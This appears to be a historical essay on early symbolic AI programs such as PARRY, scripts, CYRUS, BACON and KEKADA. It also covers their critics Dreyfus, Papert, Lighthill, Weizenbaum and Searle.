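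Each belief joined a concept, such as Russia, to a predicate, and each concept had a positive or negative value. To test whether a new statement was credible, the program searched its stored beliefs for similar cases. If several Communist countries had subverted their neighbours, it would rate as credible a claim that another had done the same. When a statement linked a good actor with a bad deed, the program tried to explain the deed away, for example by finding a bad actor who controlled the good one. By the 1970s Abelson had added a general plot, in which Communists scheme to dominate the world and will succeed unless the free world uses its full power, which misguided liberals prevent it from doing. The program could fit a news event into this plot and derive what would happen next. It became known as the Goldwater machine, after the conservative senator who lost the 1964 presidential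 election.

A program of this kind accepts too many claims. Its credibility test does not rule out that China built the Berlin Wall, since China was Communist and Communists built such walls. The machine was also less general than it looked, because some of Goldwater's politics was in its rules rather than its stored beliefs. The rules sorted actors into good and bad and explained away the exceptions, which was itself part of the ideology. A programmer therefore could not have turned the machine into the liberal Adlai Stevenson by typing in Stevenson's opinions.

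### A simulated paranoid patient

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, chose to simulate paranoia, a condition in which rigid thinking is a symptom. His program, PARRY, played a patient in a first psychiatric interview, which a doctor conducted by typing. *Artificial Paranoia* (Colby, Weber and Hilf, 1971) gives the patient a life story. He is a single, 28-year-old post office clerk who likes horse racing. He once attacked a bookmaker who he thought had cheated him. It later occurred to him that bookmakers pay the underworld for protection, and he now believes that gangsters are after him.

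The theory behind PARRY is that a paranoid person searches whatever others say for signs that they mean him harm. The program scanned each sentence for key words in a fixed order: first any suggestion that the patient was mentally ill, then any mention of the Mafia, then sensitive subjects such as his family, religion or looks, and then "flare" topics. These were eight subjects, such as the police, that the programmers had ranked by how closely they related to his fears. Each flare topic pointed to another, so a doctor who asked about one would be led by stages towards the Mafia.

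Three numbers on a scale from 0 to 20 represented fear, anger and mistrust. A threat raised fear and an insult raised anger, according to the rule

new level = old level + r × (20 − old level),

where r is a fraction that depends on the provocation. Suppose that r is 0.4 and anger starts at 0. One insult raises it to 8, and a second, before it has had time to fall, raises it to 12.8. Anger then falls by 1 after each exchange and fear by 0.3. Mistrust also rises with each provocation but falls by only 0.05, and it has a minimum that rises too. If its formulas use the same fraction r, the first insult raises mistrust from 0 to 4 and its minimum to 0.8. Anger would be gone after eight exchanges, while mistrust would take 64 to reach its new minimum. A compliment normally calmed the patient, but it made him angrier if mistrust was already high.

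The levels determined the style of the reply. When fear was high, PARRY gave evasive replies or ended the interview, and when anger was high and fear was lower, it counter-attacked. It then took most of its replies from prepared lists. Colby and colleagues said that the particular numbers were somewhat arbitrary and were not part of the theory.

They also acknowledged how little English the program could handle. When it could not interpret a sentence, it often brought up gangsters again or made another remark about the current flare topic, and a doctor would take this for paranoid rigidity. This did not always hide the program's limits, since three clinicians who interviewed early versions diagnosed brain damage. Paranoia was still an unusually favourable case, because a simulated patient with wide interests and an open mind would have had to follow the conversation.

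### What the psychiatrists could and could not tell

Popular accounts often conflate two tests of PARRY. Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) report the first in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes*. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a hospital patient diagnosed with paranoia. Nobody told them that one might be a program. They rated each reply, and each interviewee as a whole, from 0 to 9 for paranoia. The researchers also mailed transcripts to 105 other psychiatrists, 33 of whom returned usable ratings.

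PARRY came in a strong version, with delusions about the Mafia, and a weak version, which was merely suspicious. The table shows who received the higher final rating in the 41 comparisons.

| Version of PARRY | PARRY rated higher | Tie | Patient rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Weak | 4 | 2 | 18 |

Overall, the ratings put PARRY close to the patients, but the separate rows are more informative. Changing PARRY's settings made it seem more or less paranoid to experts, as the theory predicted. A third transcript, from a patient who was not paranoid, received almost all zeros, so the typed format did not in itself make an interview sound paranoid.

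In the second test, reported in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients ...* (1972), Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists, told them that one patient in each pair was a program, and asked them to identify it. Of the 41 who answered, 21 chose correctly, as did 32 of 67 computer scientists. The computer scientists' result is the source of the 48 per cent success rate that popular accounts often attribute to the 33 psychiatrists of the first test.

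These results are close to guessing, but the sample of psychiatrists was so small that their true success rate could have been anywhere from about 36 to 66 per cent. More importantly, the judges could only read the interviews, and the doctors who had asked the questions did not know about the program, so they had no reason to ask questions that might expose it. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing could interview it themselves.

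Colby's group distinguished imitating paranoia from explaining it. They would have taken it as evidence of an explanation if the model had predicted an unknown feature of paranoia, or if a treatment that changed the program had also worked on patients, but neither had happened. PARRY also had no past beyond its prepared story, began every interview in the same condition, and did not explain how anyone becomes paranoid. The 1971 program is mainly a theory of how a suspicious person responds to half an hour of questions. *The Interaction of Inferences, Affects, and Intentions in a Model of Paranoia* (Faught, Colby and Parkison, 1974) describes a later version with more machinery for drawing inferences and forming intentions.

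### Scripts and the ordinary day

Accounts of routine activities leave out most of the details. In *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977), Abelson and the computer scientist Roger Schank proposed an explanation of how readers fill in these gaps. They called a stored description of a familiar sequence of events a script. Their main example was a visit to a restaurant.

The restaurant script has roles (customer, waiter, cook, cashier) and props (tables, a menu, food, money). It can start only if the customer is hungry and has money. At the end, the customer is less hungry and has less money. An example story is "Anna went to a restaurant. She ordered soup. She left a large tip and went home."

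| Scene | Actions in the script | In the story? |
|---|---|---|
| Entering | the customer goes in and sits down | only that she went |
| Ordering | the customer reads the menu and orders; the cook prepares the food | only that she ordered soup |
| Eating | the waiter brings the food; the customer eats it | no |
| Leaving | the customer pays, tips the waiter and goes | only the tip and going home |

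A program that matches the first sentence to the script puts Anna in the role of customer, and the second sentence identifies the food as soup. Because the third matches the last scene, the program fills in the usual scenes in between and can answer that Anna ate soup and paid for it. Schank also reduced the actions to about a dozen primitive acts. Paying and tipping, for example, both transfer possession of money, so a program can draw some of the same conclusions from either. John Searle later aimed his Chinese room argument at programs of this type.

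The event calculus can leave a gap in a story open, while a script fills it with whatever normally happens. People also fill gaps this way when they read, but the result can be wrong, since Anna may have found a fly in the soup and left the soup uneaten. A script also can't explain why anyone would tell the story, because people seldom report a visit that went to plan. Schank and Abelson therefore added plans and goals to deal with unfamiliar events.

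Scripts also faced a psychological difficulty. Gordon Bower, John Black and Terrence Turner reported in 1979 that people sometimes confused events from similar scripts, such as visits to a doctor and to a dentist. This would be unlikely if each script were a separate block. Schank responded by breaking scripts into smaller parts, such as sitting in a waiting room, that several kinds of event could share.

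### Remembering for Cyrus Vance

Janet Kolodner, a student of Schank's at Yale, used this idea in a program called CYRUS. It stored and organised events from the working life of Cyrus Vance, the US Secretary of State from 1977 to 1980, and answered questions as if from his memory. Kolodner chose Vance because he was in the news often enough to supply plenty of events, and because these were of only a few kinds, mostly meetings, journeys and official dinners.

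Each category in CYRUS recorded what events of that kind usually have in common and indexed individual events by their differences. Most diplomatic meetings involve foreign officials, so the presence of one was useless as an index, while the topic of the meeting was a good one. The program revised its categories as it received new events. If several meetings with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, concerned arms control, it could form a new category for them and then predict that the next one would too.

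CYRUS reconstructed the circumstances of an event before looking for it, because it could not search through everything it had stored. For example, Kolodner asked it whether Vance's wife had ever met the wife of Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister. The program had no list of people Mrs Vance had met, so it inferred that two such women would probably meet at a social occasion with their husbands, such as a state dinner, and searched for dinners that fitted.

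When Vance resigned, Kolodner began a second database for his successor, Edmund Muskie. The two databases started with the same categories, but their later categories differed because the events did. In this precise but limited sense, a person's history shapes how he remembers. It is less certain how much this explains about human memory. Kolodner had to fill gaps in the psychological theory with intuition to make the program run, and Kolodner and Barsalou (1982) discussed the resulting questions in *Psychological Issues Raised by an AI Model of Reconstructive Memory*.

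CYRUS worked from the public diary of an official, Cyrus Vance. A biographer would probably start with Vance's resignation, which he submitted because he opposed the attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran by force. Categories for meetings, journeys and dinners have no obvious place for such a decision of conscience.

### Plot units and Toynbee's Jesus

Wendy Lehnert, another of Schank's former students, looked for the shape of a story in what went well or badly for each character. In her theory of plot units (1981), a character has positive events (+), negative events (−) and mental states such as wanting something (M). Links between them record that one motivates another, brings it about or ends it, or that two are the same event under different descriptions. Small patterns of this sort have familiar names:

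| Plot unit | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Success | M brings about + |
| Failure | M brings about − |
| Loss | − ends an earlier + |
| Resolution | + ends an earlier − |
| Hidden blessing | a − and a + are the same event |

Larger units involve two people. In the retaliation unit, one person's act is a − for another, who wants to strike back and succeeds. That success is a + for the avenger and a − for the first offender. To summarise a story, a program finds all the units, connects any two that share an event or state, and builds the summary around the unit with the most connections.

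Lehnert, the political scientist Hayward Alker and Daniel Schneider applied the method to Arnold Toynbee's *A Study of History*. In a long appendix called "Christus Patiens", Toynbee had compared the Gospel story of Jesus with stories about doomed heroes and reformers of the Greek and Roman world. Lehnert, Alker and Schneider (1983) presented *The Heroic Jesus*, whose subtitle refers to the "affective plot structure" of Toynbee's text, and published a longer study in 1985. In *Toynbee's Jesus*, Alker (2010) considers the same material by asking how people find meaning in their lives.

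Plot units suit Toynbee's project well, because a common pattern of links can show what two stories share when their names, places and events differ. But a person has to choose the links. The crucifixion, for example, is a loss for the disciples. If the resurrection undoes that loss, the pattern is a resolution. If the death itself saves mankind, the pattern is a hidden blessing. A reader who believes neither may see only a failure. Theologians have argued about this for centuries, and a program has to be given one reading as input. It can then work out consistently what that reading implies for the whole plot, and show where two readings differ.

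### BACON finds Kepler's third law

Herbert Simon thought that scientific discovery was problem solving of the kind he and Newell had studied, and so a matter of heuristic search. In the late 1970s Pat Langley, working with him at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote a series of programs called BACON that looked for laws in tables of numbers. Three of their rules are enough to find Kepler's third law of planetary motion:

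- If a quantity has the same value in every row, state that as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, consider their ratio.
- If one rises while the other falls, consider their product.

Let D be a planet's average distance from the sun, with the Earth's as 1, and P the time it takes to go round, in years. BACON starts with the columns for D and P and adds the rest:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
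|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A planet's distance D and period P rise together, so BACON forms the ratio D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D to get D²/P. (Multiplying by P would only give D back.) D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies these two to get D³/P². The values of D³/P² are within about 0.2 per cent of 1. If the programmer has set BACON to ignore differences of that size, it reports that D³/P² = 1, which means that the square of a planet's period equals the cube of its distance.

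*Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (1979) describes a version that could also treat a law it had found as data for a further search, and discard variables that made no difference. It rediscovered Coulomb's law of electrical force and the ideal gas law, among others. A later version could introduce quantities that nobody had measured. When two liquids at different temperatures mix, the final temperature depends partly on each liquid's specific heat. BACON could assign each liquid a number for this property and check whether it held in other mixtures.

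Langley, Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow collected this work in *Scientific Discovery* (1987). The philosopher Thagard, who reviewed the book, thought it showed how fruitful a computational approach could be. It challenged a common view in the philosophy of science, held by Karl Popper, that we can use logic to analyse how scientists test a theory but not how they come up with it.

### Krebs's notebooks

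BACON derives Kepler's law through different steps from the ones Kepler took. In 1988, Deepak Kulkarni and Simon aimed for a closer match to the historical process with KEKADA, a program that simulated Hans Krebs's discovery of how the liver makes urea. They could attempt this because the historian Frederic Holmes had reconstructed the work almost day by day from Krebs's laboratory notebooks and interviews with him.

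In 1931 Krebs and his student Kurt Henseleit were adding various substances to thin slices of liver and measuring how much urea formed. When they added ornithine, an amino acid, together with ammonia, urea formed unexpectedly fast. Krebs tested whether related substances had the same effect, varied the quantities, and found that a little ornithine could produce a great deal of urea, which suggested that the reaction was not using up the ornithine. By 1932 he had worked out a cycle in which the liver turns ornithine into other compounds, releases urea and gets the ornithine back.

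KEKADA had rules for proposing experiments, setting the expected range of a result, and forming hypotheses. It treated a result outside that range as a surprise and made it the next problem to investigate. It might then try to determine which ingredient was responsible, or whether similar substances behaved the same way. People had to supply the experimental results. Given Krebs's chemical knowledge and the ornithine result, the program followed a path much like his. Some of its rules applied only to biochemistry, but the rules for pursuing a surprise would make sense in many other sciences.

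Kulkarni and Simon had built KEKADA from the record they compared it with, so the match has the same weakness as the one between GPS and the students who inspired it. The record also has limits. In *Laboratory Notebooks*, Holmes (1990) considered how far historians should rely on such documents rather than on the institutions in which scientists work. KEKADA begins after Krebs had learned to use tissue slices in Otto Warburg's laboratory in Berlin.

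### The dispute of 1989

The philosopher Peter Slezak thought the programs had settled an argument about the causes of scientific belief. In 1976 David Bloor, a sociologist at Edinburgh, had called for a "strong programme" in the study of science that would explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Its followers looked especially for social causes, such as the interests of a class or profession. In "Scientific Discovery by Computer as Empirical Refutation of the Strong Programme", published in *Social Studies of Science* in 1989, Slezak argued that BACON had found Kepler's law without having a class, profession or interests, so social causes could not be necessary to explain the law's content.

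The journal printed replies from several critics, including Collins's *Computers and the sociology of scientific knowledge* (1989). They objected mainly that people had already chosen BACON's data, variables and notation. The run above supports this. A planet has no fixed distance from the sun in Ptolemy's astronomy, so the column headed D already depends on a Copernican view of the planets. Someone also had to leave out the planets' brightness, colour and supposed influence on human affairs. BACON.3 could discard some irrelevant variables, but only from a list that a person had drawn up. Even the formula is modern, since Kepler stated his law as a proportion, not as D³/P².

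Simon answered partly with an experiment. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary figures without saying what they measured. Four found Kepler's law, a fifth came close, and their remarks as they worked showed search rules similar to BACON's. This is good evidence that people can find the law the way BACON does, but it doesn't meet the critics' objection, because the experimenters had again picked the two columns.

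Simon could also give a more general reply, because he counted the contents of memory as part of a thinker's environment. On that view, a society affects a scientist's discoveries through what it has taught him, and a program that starts with the same knowledge presupposes that influence. Other programs would be needed to choose variables and design instruments, as KEKADA was to choose experiments. This is a reasonable research plan, but adopting it means conceding most of what the critics wanted. In *Simulating What?*, Collins (2011) still objected to simulating one small aspect of science, as BACON does, and then claiming to have a machine that can "do science".

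Slezak refutes the view that a law's content can come only from social interests. Anyone who looks for a simple constant relation in those two columns will be led to the same powers of D and P, whatever their class or century. But Bloor had said explicitly that beliefs have non-social causes too. His programme concerned why particular people came to hold their beliefs, and a computer's success in 1979 cannot show what persuaded Kepler.

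The programs are stronger evidence against Popper. They show that the step from a well-chosen table to a law, which can look like a flash of genius, may need only a few rules of thumb. In 1596, Kepler published a first, mistaken attempt to relate the planets' periods to their distances, and he found the right relation in 1618. BACON finds it in three steps, but its starting table already specifies which two quantities to compare.

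## Objections from informal skill, meaning and judgment, 1965 to 1990

Somebody had to choose the two columns of figures before BACON could find Kepler's law. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, had argued since 1965 that symbolic AI relied on people for choices like this, and that no set of rules could replace them. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) named three human abilities that he thought an analysis in terms of digital programs left out: being dimly aware of things at the edge of attention, telling the essential from the accidental, and coping with ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four types and thought programmers could manage only two. The other two, in his view, would require an entirely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only existing example.

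Dreyfus also wanted to know why researchers were so confident when, as he saw it, their programs had stopped improving. His answer in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) was that they relied on four assumptions:

- The biological assumption is that at some level, usually that of the neurons, the brain works with on/off switches.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to bits of information.
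- The epistemological assumption is that people can express all knowledge in formal rules.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of facts that are independent of one another.

He complained that researchers treated these hypotheses as axioms, so that no failed program could count against them.

### Switches and protocols

Dreyfus pointed out that although a neuron either fires or does not, like a switch, the brain is a digital computer only if each pulse corresponds to a step in its processing. If the rate of firing is what matters, the brain is more like a slide rule, which represents numbers as continuous lengths. John von Neumann, who helped design the first modern computers, had suspected in 1956 that nerves work partly in this way.

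Dreyfus argued against the idea that neurons are switches, but by 1972 few AI researchers still believed it, and symbolic AI did not need it, since a formal system can run on any suitable material. His other point about the brain has held up better. He noted that even a brain made entirely of digital units might follow no heuristic program, because it might be a vast network of randomly connected neurons.

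Dreyfus began his attack on the psychological assumption with Newell and Simon's comparisons between people and programs. They had claimed that one program completely explained a student's behaviour on a task, "with five exceptions of varying degrees of seriousness". Dreyfus asked what people would have thought of Galileo if he had announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. He accepted that a good theory can survive anomalies. For sixty years, Newton's theory predicted only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the earth. But the theory already worked elsewhere, and the best mathematicians in Europe kept working on the discrepancy. Dreyfus said that Newell and Simon instead noted their exceptions and moved on to another task.

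This is a good objection to the claim that the protocols had established general laws of thought. But it is too strict a standard for a new psychological theory, since a program that predicted most of what one person said would still have been ahead of its rivals.

Dreyfus also argued that following a rule requires further rules for applying it. Suppose someone picks a red square out of a display of coloured shapes. If he does this by following instructions, one of them might be to count the sides. He then needs instructions for recognising a side, and others for telling red from blue. Either the instructions go on for ever or at some point he responds without following any.

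A computer can follow its rules without further rules for applying them. Turing's device for testing even numbers, for example, needs no rule for reading its table, because its construction makes each step follow from the last. Dreyfus answered that if people can respond without instructions at the lowest level, they might do so at higher levels too. The regress of rules therefore undermines the argument that minds must run on rules, though it doesn't show that they don't.

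### Planets and bicycles

One can hold that rules describe what people do without claiming that people follow them. Dreyfus used planets and bicycles to show the difference. Planets move according to differential equations but do not solve them. A cyclist keeps his balance by steering through a series of curves whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of his speed. Few cyclists know this formula, and there is no reason to think that they follow it unconsciously. It describes what a successful rider achieves, but not what happens in his mind or brain.

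The same holds for BACON, whose steps lead to Kepler's law although Kepler took a different route. The distinction doesn't rule out that people use hidden rules. Ruling that out would take another kind of evidence, but Dreyfus relied mainly on what people notice about their own thinking.

An engineer might reply that a machine could still use the cyclist's formula to balance. Dreyfus called this hope the epistemological assumption. It is the belief that all orderly behaviour has a formal description and that a computer can use this description to reproduce the behaviour.

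Physics seems to support both claims. If the nervous system obeys physical laws, a computer could in principle reproduce its behaviour by solving the equations for every part of it. Dreyfus accepted this but thought it didn't help symbolic AI, because such a computer would be processing information about chemistry, not about the chess position or shopping list the person was thinking of. He also doubted that such a simulation was practical. The physicist Hans Bremermann had calculated that no system can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram. By his figures, a computer the size of the earth, running for as long as the earth has existed, could not have worked through the 10¹²⁰ possibilities in a game of chess. This seriously limits exhaustive search, but nobody had shown that simulating a brain would require nearly that much computation.

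Dreyfus turned to language to attack the claim about reproducing behaviour. The linguist Noam Chomsky had produced formal rules for telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones by leaving out how people use sentences on particular occasions. Dreyfus gave the example "The idea is in the pen", said during a conversation about promising authors. A listener would find the sentence odd but understand it at once. A program with rules about the size of objects that fit into fountain pens and playpens would have to reject the sentence or guess. The programmer could add a rule for this use of "in", but only after a person had understood the sentence without one.

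### At home

The ontological assumption matters most to the formal treatment of the past. McCarthy's situations were complete states of the world, and one of his fluents was being at home. Dreyfus objected that being at home is not a physical state. A man can be at home while standing in his garden. He can also be inside his own house without being at home, if he has just bought it and his furniture hasn't arrived. Being at home depends on buying, renting and moving in, which in turn depend on other customs.

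Minsky had estimated that a machine would need about 100,000 facts to behave sensibly in ordinary situations and a million for great intelligence, and he told sceptics they could multiply these figures by ten. Dreyfus thought that the number did not matter, since facts are relevant only in a context. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had argued that no program could translate "The box was in the pen", because the translator has to know that a toy box fits into a playpen and not into a fountain pen. Minsky proposed giving the machine some common-sense physics. Dreyfus observed that if someone whispers the sentence in a James Bond film, the pen may well be a fountain pen, even though the facts about size are the same.

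The program has to recognise what sort of situation it is in. It could look for features such as the number of people present, their clothes, the temperature or the day of the week, but which of these are relevant depends on the situation it has yet to recognise. Bringing in a wider context repeats the problem, because the program then has to recognise that context. If there is a widest context, which Dreyfus identified with the human way of life as a whole, the program has no wider one by which to recognise it.

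Dreyfus argued that people are always in some situation, and that they carry over expectations from what was happening a moment ago. He considered whether a programmer could copy this by giving a machine a baby's built-in responses, such as those to nipples and smiles, and letting it learn. He admitted that this might work, but said that nobody in AI was attempting it and that it left unexplained how fixed responses turn into a flexible grasp of situations. This conclusion is much weaker than his claim that nobody could ever program the human form of life.

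### Concerns and a past

Dreyfus held that a person is someone to whom things matter, not a store of facts with a model of itself. In the preface to Dreyfus's book, the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger remarks that Dreyfus thought computers were limited less by lacking a mind than by lacking a body. A chair makes sense to creatures that bend at the waist and get tired. Hunger, fatigue and danger make some things stand out and others fade before anyone reasons about them.

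Dreyfus located memory in the same surroundings. He wrote that his own memories were in the look of a familiar chair or "the threatening air of a street corner where I was once hurt". Someone who was attacked at that corner sees it differently from the start, without first having to retrieve a record of the attack. In Cassie's network, by contrast, a sentence about an earlier act is stored with the other sentences and has no effect until a procedure looks it up.

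A person's concerns also change, and this changes how they see their past. Dreyfus wrote that when a man falls in love, he comes to need a particular woman he did not need before. He then sees his earlier life as one in which she was missing. Adding an event to the end of one of Reiter's histories changes neither the earlier entries nor the list of fluents, so a program would need another mechanism to represent this change in how the man sees his past.

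Some programs had the beginnings of a history. In Kolodner's program CYRUS, earlier meetings affected how the program stored later ones. But Kolodner had decided which features of a meeting to record, and no meeting mattered to the program. A programmer could try to give a program concerns by adding a table of goals. Dreyfus replied that a program uses such a table only at set moments, whereas a person's interests guide what he notices all the time. This was true of the programs Dreyfus knew, but it does not rule out a program whose goals affect every step.

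His criticism of Minsky's self-models is less convincing. He argued that if all knowledge requires a model, a person needs a model of himself, a model of that model, and so on without end, and he concluded that the theory was incoherent. But Minsky introduced the higher models to answer particular questions, such as what kind of thing one is, so a person who never asks about his model of his model doesn't need a description of it.

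### Papert and the chess game

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, answered the 1965 report at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He began with introspection. A chess player may feel that he grasps the board as a whole, but Papert argued that this feeling is no evidence of how a machine must play, and little evidence of how the player's brain works. As an example, he noted that when he looked at a clear blue sky, he saw no sign of the separate cells in his retina.

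He also accused Dreyfus of concluding that a problem was insoluble because one obvious method failed. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry, although programmers had many faster methods. (A telephone directory in alphabetical order is a familiar case. Opening it in the middle and discarding the wrong half each time finds one name among a million in about twenty steps.)

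Papert also criticized what he called the "superhuman human fallacy". Dreyfus had imagined a man betting on horses. Any number of facts might decide the race, including whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine that left some of them out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert agreed, but pointed out that this is also true of every human who bets on horses.

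Papert's deepest complaint was that Dreyfus asked whether computers could do something when he should have asked how well. Dreyfus had classed checkers as programmable and chess as not programmable. A checkers player has about seven legal moves in an average position and a chess player about 30, so looking six moves ahead produces 117,649 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. But looking eleven moves ahead in checkers produces nearly two billion, so the games differ only in degree.

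In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and he enjoyed telling how a ten-year-old beat one. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT that entered human tournaments that year. Dreyfus lost badly. When a newsletter printed the game next to his remark, he protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction. Papert thought that if Mac Hack was a significant advance, Dreyfus's way of finding the limits of computers was unreliable. But if Dreyfus denied that it was one because it had neither become world champion nor thought like a human, Papert thought he was asking for more than ordinary human ability.

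The game showed that a careless sentence and an estimate of where the limit lay were wrong. It barely weakened the argument about context, because the rules of chess settle in advance what can be relevant and exclude such things as the colour of the board and the time of day.

### What later AI did to the argument

Dreyfus was right that Simon's predictions of 1957 would fail and that ordinary understanding would be harder to program than logic. With his brother Stuart, an engineer, he developed the account of skill in *Mind over Machine* (1986), in which a beginner learning to drive follows explicit rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, while an expert no longer uses them and simply sees what to do. In one informal test, the brothers had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about once a second. Kaplan still outplayed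 a slightly weaker master. This is good evidence that strong players do not depend on conscious calculation, but it does not count against Simon's later view that they recognise tens of thousands of stored patterns, since recognition can be just as quick and effortless.

His forecast about hardware has fared worse. In the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) lists four fields in which Dreyfus found stagnation: game playing, translation, pattern recognition and problem solving. Wollowski judges that neural networks now outperform people in all but problem solving, which has advanced rapidly since Dreyfus wrote. That is generous about translation, but even a more cautious judgment would contradict Dreyfus, because these networks run on digital computers.

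Dreyfus's conclusion was more at fault than his argument. His reasons counted against programs in which programmers write down the relevant facts and rules, but he extended them to every program a digital computer could run, even though he had observed that a digital computer can simulate a network of neurons without following a heuristic program. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus made a better distinction, between using computers to manipulate symbols that represent the world and using them to model the brain. They noted that the units inside a network need not stand for any feature a person could recognise. Such a network, like a cyclist, can produce skilled behaviour without containing the rules an observer uses to describe it.

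### Lighthill's explosion

Papert had said that Dreyfus paid no attention to quantities. Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid dynamics, raised an objection that depended on them. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him to survey the field, and his report appeared in 1973. He saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the nervous system, but not in the general work on robots and problem solving that was supposed to connect the two.

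Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote his main technical charge, that researchers had failed to recognise the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine items of knowledge grows far faster than the number of items. Suppose that solving a problem means finding three facts and using them in the right order. With 100 facts, there are about a million possibilities, and with 1,000 facts, about a billion. A program that works well in a small demonstration may therefore become useless when given the knowledge it would need in real life.

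McCarthy replied in a review of the report that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. He was right, since heuristics are meant to contain it. He and Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, also argued against Lighthill in a televised debate in 1973. The better technical answer was that knowledge can shrink a search as well as enlarge it. DENDRAL used chemists' knowledge of molecules to rule out most candidate structures before examining them. But this works only if the program applies the right knowledge at the right time, which again raises Dreyfus's question about relevance.

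The Council cut its support for most British AI research after the report. However, the combinatorial explosion was not a problem only for symbolic AI. Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that neural networks faced it too, and that both kinds of program had solved easy problems without showing that their methods would work on harder ones.

### ELIZA and the judge

Dreyfus's colleagues in AI avoided being seen at lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, also disagreed with him but made a point of eating with him in public. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus credited Weizenbaum with being the only AI researcher who understood how much conversation depends on its setting. Weizenbaum had learned this from ELIZA, a program he described in 1966.

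In its best-known version, ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for a keyword in what a person typed and used a pattern attached to that word to cut the sentence into pieces. One pattern was any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". In "It seems that you hate me", this pattern picked out "hate", and a template paired with that pattern produced the reply "What makes you think I hate you?" When ELIZA found no keyword, it gave a vague reply or returned to an earlier remark.

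Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem ignorant without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a purpose in asking. The person at the keyboard made the same assumption about the program, and so supplied the understanding it lacked.

People attributed more understanding to ELIZA than Joseph Weizenbaum expected. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but when she tried it she soon asked him to leave the room. In 1966 Kenneth Colby, who later created PARRY, and two colleagues suggested that a computer might one day treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was appalled that a psychiatrist could think of therapy this way, and the experience led him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

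In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that nobody should give a computer a task that calls for wisdom, or put one in place of a person where the work requires respect, understanding or love. He accepted that computers could make legal decisions and psychiatric judgments and might sometimes get them right. But he thought that a person's judgment grows out of having a body, a childhood and dealings with other people, so a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns.

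Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing. He wrote that the explanation of a human act ends in "Because I chose to", and that of a mechanical act in "Because you told me to". If a program adds two years to a sentence because the defendant has a previous conviction, the explanation ends with the rule that a programmer gave the program. A judge can follow the same rule, but she can also set it aside, and she has to answer for doing either.

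Weizenbaum feared that computers would help people avoid such answers. During the secret American bombing of Cambodia, Pentagon computers turned the records of real raids into false reports. A senior admiral later told the Senate it was unfortunate that they had become slaves to the computers. People had given the orders and written the programs, so the remark supports Weizenbaum's complaint about responsibility far more than it excuses the admiral.

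In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum quoted McCarthy's question of what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and said it was obscene even to ask. McCarthy's 1976 review, "An Unreasonable Book", called the book "moralistic and incoherent". McCarthy complained that Weizenbaum named no particular task that computers could not do. He also thought the moral claims were dangerous, because "when moralizing is both vehement and vague, it invites authoritarian abuse".

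Weizenbaum's conclusion was about what people ought to do, so the complaint that he named no task impossible for computers does not answer it. The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. Weizenbaum objected even to research on speech recognition, because he expected governments to use it to monitor telephone calls. They could, but it also lets deaf people read what others are saying, and he offered no method for weighing such uses against each other. His argument is also stronger for judges than for therapists. A defendant can reasonably demand that a person take responsibility for his sentence, however accurate the calculation, but a patient with no therapist may care mostly about whether the program helps, which a clinical trial could test.

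### The Chinese room

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, asked whether a program that gave perfect answers would understand them. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) he took his example from Roger Schank's story-understanding programs at Yale. In the story, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burnt, and storms out without paying. A program with a restaurant script could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include that fact. Searle argued against the claim, which he called strong AI, that such a program literally understands the story. He did not object to using programs as tools for studying the mind.

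He imagined himself alone in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with characters on them. He finds the same shapes in the book, copies out the characters it prescribes, and passes them back. He does not know that the slips contain a story and questions about it, or that he is returning answers. The argument runs as follows:

1. Someone who knows no Chinese could carry out, by hand, any program for answering questions in Chinese.
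2. With a good enough program, his answers would be as good as those of a Chinese speaker.
3. He would still not understand a word of Chinese.
4. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that he lacks.
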